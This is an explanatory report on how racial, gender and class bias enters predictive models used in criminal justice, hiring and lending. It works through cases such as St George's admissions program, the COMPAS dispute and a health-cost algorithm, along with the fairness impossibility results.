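# How socioeconomic, gender and racial bias enters AI systems through training data from criminal justice, hiring and lending

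## What a model learns from records of past decisions

Courts, employers and lenders use statistical models to score people. A score may estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or that a borrower will repay, and a judge or bank then acts on it. Developers build these models from records about earlier defendants, job applicants and borrowers. Police, courts, employers and lenders produced most of those records in their ordinary work. If these institutions treated people differently by race, gender or class, a model can learn that difference from the records, often without anyone intending it and sometimes even when the data don't include race or gender.

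### From a record to a decision

Models usually learn from past decisions through supervised learning, a form of machine learning. The developer supplies examples, and a computer works out which characteristics go together with which outcomes. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) contrasts machine learning with the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, for which specialists had to supply the knowledge.

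For example, a bank might want to know whether a woman applying for a loan will repay it. Her record holds three features, the recorded facts that the model takes as input: an income of $35,000, three years in her present job, and one missed payment. The bank already knows whether its past borrowers repaid, and this recorded outcome is the label, which is 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. The past borrowers' features and labels make up the training sample.

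Logistic regression, a common kind of model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights and constant whose scores best fit the labels in the training sample. Suppose a bank's model ends up with weights of 0.04 for every $1,000 of income, 0.1 for every year in the job and −0.9 for every missed payment, and a constant of 0.3. For a woman who earns $35,000, has been in her job for three years and has missed one payment, the sum is 1.4 + 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.1. The formula 1/(1 + e^−1.1) converts this to 0.75, an estimated 75% chance that she will repay. The bank lends only above a threshold of 0.80, so it refuses her. Without the missed payment, her score would have been 0.88 and she would have got the loan.

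The bank chose the threshold, but the weights came from the sample of past borrowers. The weight of −0.9 means only that borrowers with a missed payment repaid less often than otherwise similar borrowers did. It would be the same whether they were careless, had lost their jobs, or had made payments that a creditor posted to the wrong account. A model with millions of weights can fit far more intricate patterns, but it also learns them from a sample of past cases.

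### Who writes the records

The records differ from one domain to another, a domain being a field of use with its own institutions and paperwork.

| Domain | Typical features and who records them | Typical labels and who records them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Past arrests (police), charges (prosecutors), convictions (courts) | New arrest (police), missed court date (court clerks) |
| Hiring | Education and work history (the applicant, in a résumé), test scores (the employer) | Interview or hire (recruiters), performance rating (managers) |
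| Lending | Debts and late payments (earlier creditors, through a credit bureau), income (the applicant) | Approval (a loan officer or an earlier model), default (the lender) |

Some of these labels record events and others record decisions. A loan default records something the borrower did. A hire records a recruiter's decision, so a model trained on past hires estimates what recruiters would decide about an applicant, which may have little to do with how well the applicant would work. An arrest is partly an event and partly a decision, because it depends on the officer as well as the suspect. The rest of this report depends heavily on how far a label can differ from what it is meant to represent, and whether that gap is larger for some groups.

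### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about biased models often mean different things by "bias". Statisticians mean systematic error, where estimates miss the true value in the same direction on average. In much public debate, the word means a difference in outcomes between groups, such as a lower hiring rate for women. The third and oldest meaning is injustice, or treating someone wrongly.

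A firm that hires electricians can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose it uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of still being in the job after a year, and hires the fifty with the highest scores.

Statistical bias, different outcomes between groups, and injustice can each occur without the other two. Suppose a firm uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of staying for a year, and hires the fifty it ranks highest. If the training sample came from unusually good years, the model might put everyone's chance ten points too high, for men and women alike. This is statistical bias, but the ranking does not change and the same fifty people get the jobs. Now suppose the estimates are exact, but the firm has just run a campaign inviting women with no experience of the trade to apply. Many do, and because beginners are more likely to leave within the year, the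 firm hires a smaller share of the women than of the men. The hiring rates differ without any error in the model, and it is hard to name anyone the firm has wronged. Finally, suppose the model marks down applicants who once reported a former employer for breaking safety rules, and that such people do leave sooner and are equally common among men and women. The estimates are accurate and the two hiring rates are equal, but it is unjust to turn people away for having reported a danger.

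In practice the three often come together, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

### Measuring differences between groups

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. If a firm hires 60 of 200 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

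In the United States, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal bodies. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants untypical, as in the electricians' campaign. When the numbers are small, a single decision can change the ratio greatly. If a firm hires five of ten men and one of five women, the ratio is 0.4, and hiring a second woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. A lender that approves 98% of men and 96% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, although it refuses women at twice the rate.

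The guidelines belong to the law of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, unless the employer can justify it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion noted that the guidelines were still in effect. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised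 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. The rule's arithmetic would still be useful if the guidelines were rescinded.

Selection rates don't account for what happened afterwards, but two other measures do. For example, a model might flag some defendants as likely to be arrested again, and a court might release 100 defendants from each of two groups. If police later arrest 40 people in group A and 20 in group B, the share arrested again, called the base rate, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flagged. If the model flagged 15 of the 60 people in group A who were not arrested again and 8 of the 80 in group B, the false positive rates are 25% and 10%.

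A model is calibrated if about 40% of people with a score of 0.4 have the outcome, and so on for every other score. Suppose 50 people in group A have a score of 0.4 and police arrest 20 of them, while 30 people in group B have that score and police arrest 12. The score then means the same thing in both groups. If police had arrested only 6 of the 30, the score would overstate the risk in group B by a factor of two. When base rates differ between groups, a model generally can't have both calibration and equal error rates. Both are also measured against the recorded label, so a model can pass either test and still be wrong about who committed crimes.

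### Why class is different in law

Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning that discrimination law restricts decisions based on them, but class usually is not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, covers "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and most such statutes elsewhere also list the attributes they protect, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains. An employer who rejects people from poor families may therefore be acting legally, unless the practice also disadvantages a listed group more than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that a distinction the statutes don't cover can still be unfair when it reinforces social inequality.

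The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but don't require any information about applicants' parents or childhood income. Researchers can't compute an impact ratio for a group without records of who belongs to it, which is one reason to expect firmer evidence on race and gender than on class.

### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London provides an early and well-documented case of a program that copied human selectors' choices. The school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first reading of the forms settled most applicants' chances. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the readers, wanted to save labour and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, to make the grading more consistent.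 He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote a program to do the same, and in 1979 ran it alongside the human panel. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), put the correlation between the program's gradings and the panel's at 90–95%. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could carry a penalty of 15 points, and being a woman carried an average penalty of three, IEEE Spectrum reports. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came upon the program in November 1986 when he passed an office where an administrator was using it. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode* that he asked the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score went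 from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Higher scores were evidently worse, and the 18-point difference matches the two penalties combined.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported St. George's to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or racial origin. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

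Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no bias of its own and only repeated what the school's selectors had already been doing. In the vocabulary above, its label was the panel's grade. The program estimated that grade with little statistical error, and it was unjust because it reproduced the panel's decisions so closely. The school took the close match as proof that the program could replace the panel, but the match could hardly have revealed the bias. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3%, so a version without the two penalties would have matched the panel almost as well.

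Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the earlier admission files as the program's training data. The term is slightly loose for the technology of 1979, because Franglen adjusted the rules himself until they fitted, but supervised learning automates the same adjustment. Collier's test also works on learned models, within limits. He changed two answers and compared the scores, without needing to read the code. The test would have shown nothing if the same information had reached the program through other features.

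At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so a simple head count made the school that discriminated look like the better of the two. Lowry and Macpherson recognized that such a percentage means little without the group's share of applicants, which is needed to work out a selection rate. The commission therefore recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin.

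### Where bias can enter

St George's shows one route, from biased decisions to a program that repeats them. Somebody can also build discrimination into a model on purpose. Leaving that aside, there are seven points at which bias can enter:

1. Records can be accurate and still describe an unequal society, in which earlier discrimination has affected people's incomes, schooling or work.
2. A label can stand in for something that nobody measured, as an arrest stands in for a crime.
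3. Outcomes may exist only for the people whom an earlier decision-maker chose. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.
4. Features such as a surname or a postcode can reveal race, gender or class to a model that does not take them as inputs.
5. Institutions record too little about some people and too much about others.
6. Training can enlarge a difference that is already in the data, and once the model is in use its decisions shape the records for the next one.
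7. Language models bring associations from the general text on which developers first trained them, before any court, employer or lender supplies a record of its own.

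## Accurate records of an unequal society

A model can perpetuate discrimination even when its training data contain no mistakes. Historical bias occurs when the data are accurate and representative of the people the model will judge, but record differences that injustice helped to produce. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more women.

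Whether a difference counts as historical bias depends on its cause. In the electricians' example, the firm hired a smaller share of the women because more of them were beginners. That gap is historical bias if apprenticeship schemes had spent decades turning women away, but not if few women had wanted to enter the trade before the campaign, and the firm's records would look the same in both cases.

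### A lender whose data are right

Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, all with the same income. In group A, 600 borrowers had inherited enough savings to cover a few months of payments. In group B, only 200 had, because banks once refused mortgages to most of their grandparents, who then had no house to pass on. In both groups, 4% of borrowers with savings default, as do 12% of those without savings. The default rate is therefore 7.2% in group A and 10.4% in group B. If the bank trains a model on these records and lends only where the estimated risk is below 10%, it will approve only applicants with savings. That means approving 60% of similar applicants from group A and 20% from group B, an impact ratio of 0.33.

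Every record at the first bank is accurate, so there are no errors to correct, and the model's estimates are calibrated in both groups. A second bank's records could show the same default rates, 7.2% in group A and 10.4% in group B, even though the true rate was 7.2% in both. This would happen if its staff waived some late payments in group A but recorded similar ones as defaults in group B. Anyone who checked the second bank's accounts would find 32 false defaults, and correcting them would close the gap.

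Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls the first bank's problem "nonaccuracy-affecting injustice" and the second bank's "accuracy-affecting injustice". She expects better data collection to reduce accuracy-affecting injustice over time, which would make the other kind a growing share of the injustice that remains.

If groups A and B were white and Black borrowers, the impact ratio could support a legal claim. The arithmetic would be the same for the children of homeowners and the children of tenants, but discrimination law would usually not apply because the difference would be one of class.

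### The case for the faithful predictor

Many people would say that the first bank's model is not biased at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A predictive model's task is to estimate how likely an outcome is for each person, given the recorded facts.
2. The model is biased against a group only if its estimates for that group are systematically worse than the truth.
3. Where injustice has left a group with less money, schooling or security, its members really do have bad outcomes more often.
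4. A model without systematic error will therefore predict bad outcomes more often for that group.
5. So a gap in predictions does not show that the model is biased. The fault lies in the society that it describes, and so does the remedy.

The middle steps are hard to deny. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) points out that if a model predicted outcomes for disadvantaged people at least as good as for everyone else, either the model would be distorted or those people would not really be disadvantaged. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) likewise separates gaps that a screening rule creates from gaps that exist before anyone applies it, such as weaker college applications from pupils whose schools had less money.

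There is also a practical argument that forcing equal error rates on an accurate model can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey of 18,000 people. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%, which included 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Screening everyone above that threshold would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. To miss 0.7% of diabetes cases in each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. They would then test some white patients unnecessarily and fail to test some Asian patients who should be screened.

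This example applies poorly to lending, because a patient at high risk of diabetes wants the test, while an applicant at high risk of default still wants the loan. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, so that "bias" means a departure from maximum profit. The first bank's model is unbiased by that standard. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

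If "bias" means systematic error, the argument for the faithful predictor is sound. But the second premise depends on that meaning, so we can't use the conclusion to decide whether acting on the predictions is just.

### Two assumptions about what lies behind the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), traced much of the disagreement to assumptions that people rarely state. They distinguished the qualities that a decision-maker cares about but cannot observe, such as the ability to repay, from the features recorded in a file. One assumption, which they called "what you see is what you get", is that the file closely reflects those qualities. Fairness then means treating people with similar files similarly. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in those qualities, so a gap between their files must come from something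 else. Fairness then requires similar results for the groups. A rule that is fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other, and it is impossible to tell from the files alone which is true.

At the second bank, the groups are alike and the files are misleading. The first bank is a harder case because its groups differ in their present ability to repay, and lending to them as if they didn't would produce more defaults. They may still be alike in the sense that group B would have repaid just as often with the same inheritance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on some sensitive characteristic that "in principle" should not exist, and makes the diagnosis conditional on a prior worldview of this kind. Default records can't supply that worldview, which has to come from history and moral judgement. Two people can therefore agree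 on every number at the first bank and still disagree about whether its model is biased.

### Mayson's mirror

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), accepts that an accurate model will show a gap wherever the outcome is unequal, but argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. A court that predicts from an unequal past therefore projects the inequality forward, whether it relies on a model or on a judge's hunch, though the hunch is less transparent. Mayson stresses that where crime rates differ between racial groups, the differences reflect social and economic divisions, not innate propensity. White men, for instance, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance.

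She also opposes adjusting predictions to remove racial differences in crime rates. If some crime really is more common in Black neighbourhoods, a model that ignores this will miss more of it, and because most crime is between people of the same race, the victims will be disproportionately Black. She would instead change the response to a high score, offering support rather than detention where possible.

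Even programs that help defendants can reproduce existing inequalities. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that gives defendants free rides to court, in which Black residents live farther from the courthouse, as they do in Boston. Spending a $10,000 budget to maximize attendance produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. A planner who looked only at attendance would thus reproduce the city's residential pattern, even though the distances are accurate and the planner made no error. In the simulation, giving Black residents half the rides reduced the number of extra appearances only slightly, to 710.

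Defenders of prediction can reply that accurate predictions are useful even when they reflect an unequal society. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of pretrial release in New York, which found that a model could in principle allow courts to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have benefited most. This is a strong reason to prefer the model to unaided judges, though it doesn't settle whether any remaining gap between groups is just.

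### Compounding injustice

Hellman argues that an accurate prediction can still wrong the person it concerns. In her account, someone compounds an injustice when they treat it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to act and their action makes the harm worse. Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse raises the chance that a woman will die within the year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The insurer didn't abuse her, but its decision makes the abuse cost her money as well.

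Two of her other cases concern hiring and lending. An employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught. A lender turns down Darnell, whose pay is low because employers discriminated against him. The lender could drop income and use credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have damaged those too.

Hellman's principle provides a reason against such decisions, but other reasons can outweigh it. She accepts that the principle may help only candidates who fall just short. She also thinks a lender needs only good evidence, not proof, that injustice caused a correlation, though weaker evidence makes the reason weaker. In Amy's case, a single insurer that disregarded abuse in its decisions might lose customers to its rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. Many US states have passed one.

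Eidelson doubts that there is any distinct wrong here. Savings would predict repayment even in a world without discrimination, so a bank that considers them isn't using an injustice against anyone. The reason an applicant lacks savings makes no difference to the bank's decision. Amy's case troubles us, he suggests, because the insurer makes badly-off people worse off and seems to accept abuse as an ordinary fact of business. Without those concerns, the bank owes a victim of past injustice what it owes anyone else equally badly off. Eidelson reports that Hellman still sees a wrong in such cases and thinks the disagreement may come down to differing intuitions. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* raises the further difficulty that, on some versions of the duty not to compound injustice, decisions made with algorithms rarely breach it.

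Eidelson still objects to the bank's rule because it contributes to what he calls patterned inequality. When poverty correlates with race, employers and lenders begin to treat race as a sign of poverty, and people who expect rejection have less reason to invest in their skills. This would be harmful even if the pattern had arisen innocently. Even a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would help maintain the pattern. His objection depends on consequences, so it can fail in particular cases. If the first bank relaxed its rule and many of the new borrowers then lost their homes, group B might be better off under the old rule.

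The two accounts may differ most on class. Hellman's principle covers Aliyah whatever her race, provided that her school's funding was unjust. Eidelson's depends on inequality following a socially salient identity, and being a tenant's child is less clearly one. Still, if either account is right, a decision can be objectionable even when the prediction behind it is accurate.

### The dispute over COMPAS

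In 2016 a similar disagreement arose over a real system. COMPAS, then a Northpointe product, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. It treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS calls medium or high risk, as predictions of reoffending.

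| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% | |
| Share rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| Share rated low, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| Share who reoffended, among those rated medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |

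ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a judge knows a defendant's rating but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so what matters is how often people with that rating do. That rate was about the same for both groups, and if anything, a high rating was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this controversy jump-started the literature on the subject.

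### Why both sides could be right

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that the two sets of figures are tied together. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then for any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

This follows from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the model correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. By the definition of PPV, it wrongly flags (1−PPV)/PPV people for each one it flags correctly. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

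For example, suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the model flags 300 of them. Because its PPV is 0.6, it also flags 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The model flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who don't, a false positive rate of about 0.17. The model is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

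Any way of equalizing the two groups' false positive rates makes the predictions worse in another respect. A court could raise the second group's rate to 0.40 by flagging another 160 people who won't reoffend, but then only 39% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other. It could instead lower the first group's rate to 0.17 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the model would then miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders. In Broward County, if PPV and FNR had been equal for Black and white defendants, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

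Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that needs no cut-off between high and low scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group; people with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both groups; and people without it have the same average score, x, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so py + (1−p)x = p, or (1−p)x = p(1−y). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Real scores fall well short of that, so they can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal.

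### What the mathematics leaves open

These results show that a court can't satisfy every measure at once, but they don't settle which one it should give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that only calibration is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* tentatively allows that a court may sometimes sacrifice calibration to equalize error rates. The answer may also depend on what the score is for, since a false positive is a serious harm if it leads to jail but may be a benefit if it leads to help with housing or treatment.

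The mathematics does not show that the base rates are correct either. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted reoffending from official records, and police may arrest people from one group more readily than people from another for the same conduct. Chouldechova's identity would hold even if the records were skewed in this way, as it would at both of the banks above, where the recorded default rates were identical but only one set was true. In Broward County the gap also appears in arrests for violent offences. Mayson notes that the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp attribute that gap to real differences in offending. She takes no position, saying she has neither the data nor the expertise to judge.

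## Labels that stand in for something unmeasured

Official records of reoffending, like those behind the COMPAS dispute, leave out everyone who reoffended without being caught. Rearrest is a proxy label, which developers use in place of an outcome they can't observe. Every proxy label contains some error, and label bias occurs when that error differs systematically between groups.

### Choosing what to predict

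A judge wants to know whether a defendant is dangerous, and an employer wants to know who will do a job well. Databases don't record either directly, so someone has to choose a recorded measure as a substitute. Choosing well depends more on knowing about policing or the workplace than on knowing statistics.

| Domain | What the decision-maker wants to know | Usual label | What else affects the label |
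|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Whether a defendant will commit another crime | Rearrest | Where police patrol, whether victims report crimes |
| Hiring | How well an applicant will work | Supervisor's rating, or tenure (time in the job) | The supervisor's opinions of men and women, how the firm treats its staff |
| Lending | Whether an applicant is creditworthy | Default | The interest rate, the lender's leniency over late payments |

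*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that parole and probation conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending. Someone who must report to an officer every week is easier to catch. Tenure has a similar weakness. If male staff drive women out of a firm, its records will show women leaving early, and a model could learn from those records that women are poor prospects. Default is probably the best of these labels, because a lender mainly wants to be repaid and its accounts show whether it was. But if a lender charges one group more interest, that group has larger instalments to pay and may default more often as a result.

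Sometimes a label covers more than the developer intended. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a British welfare department that wanted to detect fraud but used inaccurate claims as its label, which included honest mistakes as well as fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied with claimants' age and disability.

Whether an evaluation finds a racial gap can depend on which official record it uses as the outcome. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored as low-risk. Rearrest over time differed significantly by race, but return to custody without a new offence did not.

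### Why testing can't reveal the error

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 released defendants, and 200 people in each group, or 20%, offend again. The police catch half of these reoffenders in group A and a quarter in group B, which produces 100 rearrests in group A and 50 in group B. If rearrest is the label for reoffending, the recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A model that fits these labels will rate group A as twice as risky as group B, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

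Testing the model on records held out from training would not reveal the problem, because the same police produced those records. They also show rearrest rates of 10% and 5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. False positive rates don't reveal it either, because they count a correct warning as a mistake when the model flags someone who offended but was not rearrested. That group includes 100 of the 900 people in group A with no rearrest, and 150 of the 950 in group B.

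The recorded rate is the offending rate multiplied by the detection rate. If the recorded rates are 10% for one group and 5% for another, both groups might offend at 20%, with the police catching 50% of offenders in the first group and 25% in the second. Or the groups might offend at 20% and 10%, with the police catching half of the offenders in each. As with the two banks, the records alone can't show which is true. Coston warns that a model that is accurate about the proxy may pass standard evaluations even if it is "invalid with respect to the intended target".

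An analyst can ask how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion, an approach that *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) includes in its review of work on mismeasured outcomes. In Broward County, the gap between the recorded rates of 51% and 39% would vanish if the police were 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. For example, 60% of both groups might have reoffended, with the police catching 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. If the police were less likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the true gap would be wider than recorded.

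If the police caught half of the offenders in both groups, 10% of each group would be labelled as offenders, and the model would understate everyone's risk without favouring either group. With the original, unequal catch rates, a model that couldn't distinguish group A from group B using the features would give everyone a risk of 7.5%. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias did less harm when the features revealed little about group membership.

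### Health costs and health needs

To demonstrate label bias, researchers need a second, better measure of what the label stands for. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a measure for health care. They studied a commercial algorithm that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

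The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical cost over the year, which stood in for the patient's need for care.

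The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital began to enrol people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

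The reason was that hospitals and doctors spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour may contribute. The bills were accurate, like the default records at the first bank, but they were a misleading measure of need.

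Black patients had higher average costs than white patients, $8,442 against $7,540 a year, because they were sicker. Someone who compared only those averages could easily have missed the bias and might have thought that a cost label favoured Black patients.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

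| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models did not differ greatly in how well they found expensive or ill patients. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and this gap fell by 84% when the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost.

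The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the count would have missed more of their illnesses, and the true gap would be larger. The laboratory results make it unlikely that differences in diagnosis explain the gap.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

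### Managers' ratings of potential

There is no direct test of how good someone is at a job, but a firm can compare a manager's forecast with what the employee later does. Benson, Li and Shue (2022) made this comparison in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retailer. Managers rated each employee's current performance and future potential as low, medium or high.

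Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance, but 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for up to half of that gap. Compared with men who had received the same ratings, women got higher performance ratings the following year and were less likely to leave the firm, which means managers had underestimated their potential. Managers continued to rate women's potential lower even after these results.

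Performance ratings are also partly subjective, so managers might have inflated women's scores to be kind. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely, because employees never saw the ratings and sales figures for some staff also showed women doing better. The gap remained large among older employees and for promotions that didn't require a move, which is evidence against the explanation that women turned promotions down because of their children. These checks are indirect, since the researchers could not see which offers people refused. All the evidence also comes from one firm.

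In the summary published with their data, Benson, Li and Shue (2025) attribute women's lower potential ratings to stereotyping and to strategic retention. Men were more likely to quit after missing a promotion, and managers seem to have given them higher potential ratings to keep them.

The study did not involve a predictive model, but Obermeyer and colleagues list supervisors' ratings among the labels that hiring algorithms use. A model trained on this firm's potential ratings would probably score women lower, while one trained on performance ratings or tenure might slightly favour them, even with the same employees and managers.

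Potential ratings contained useful information. In the researchers' simulations, ignoring both potential and gender when choosing whom to promote nearly closed the promotion gap but lowered the expected performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance scores closed the gap and improved expected performance.

### Whether arrests overstate offending by Black people

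People often say that police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, and that rearrest therefore overstates the risk that Black defendants pose. The evidence for this is good for drug and traffic offences, where officers have a lot of choice about whom to stop. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated in certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same.

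The best-known way to test the claim for violent crime is to count how many reported offences lead to an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, did this with incident reports that police in 16 US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the 3.5 million incidents that had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

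| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
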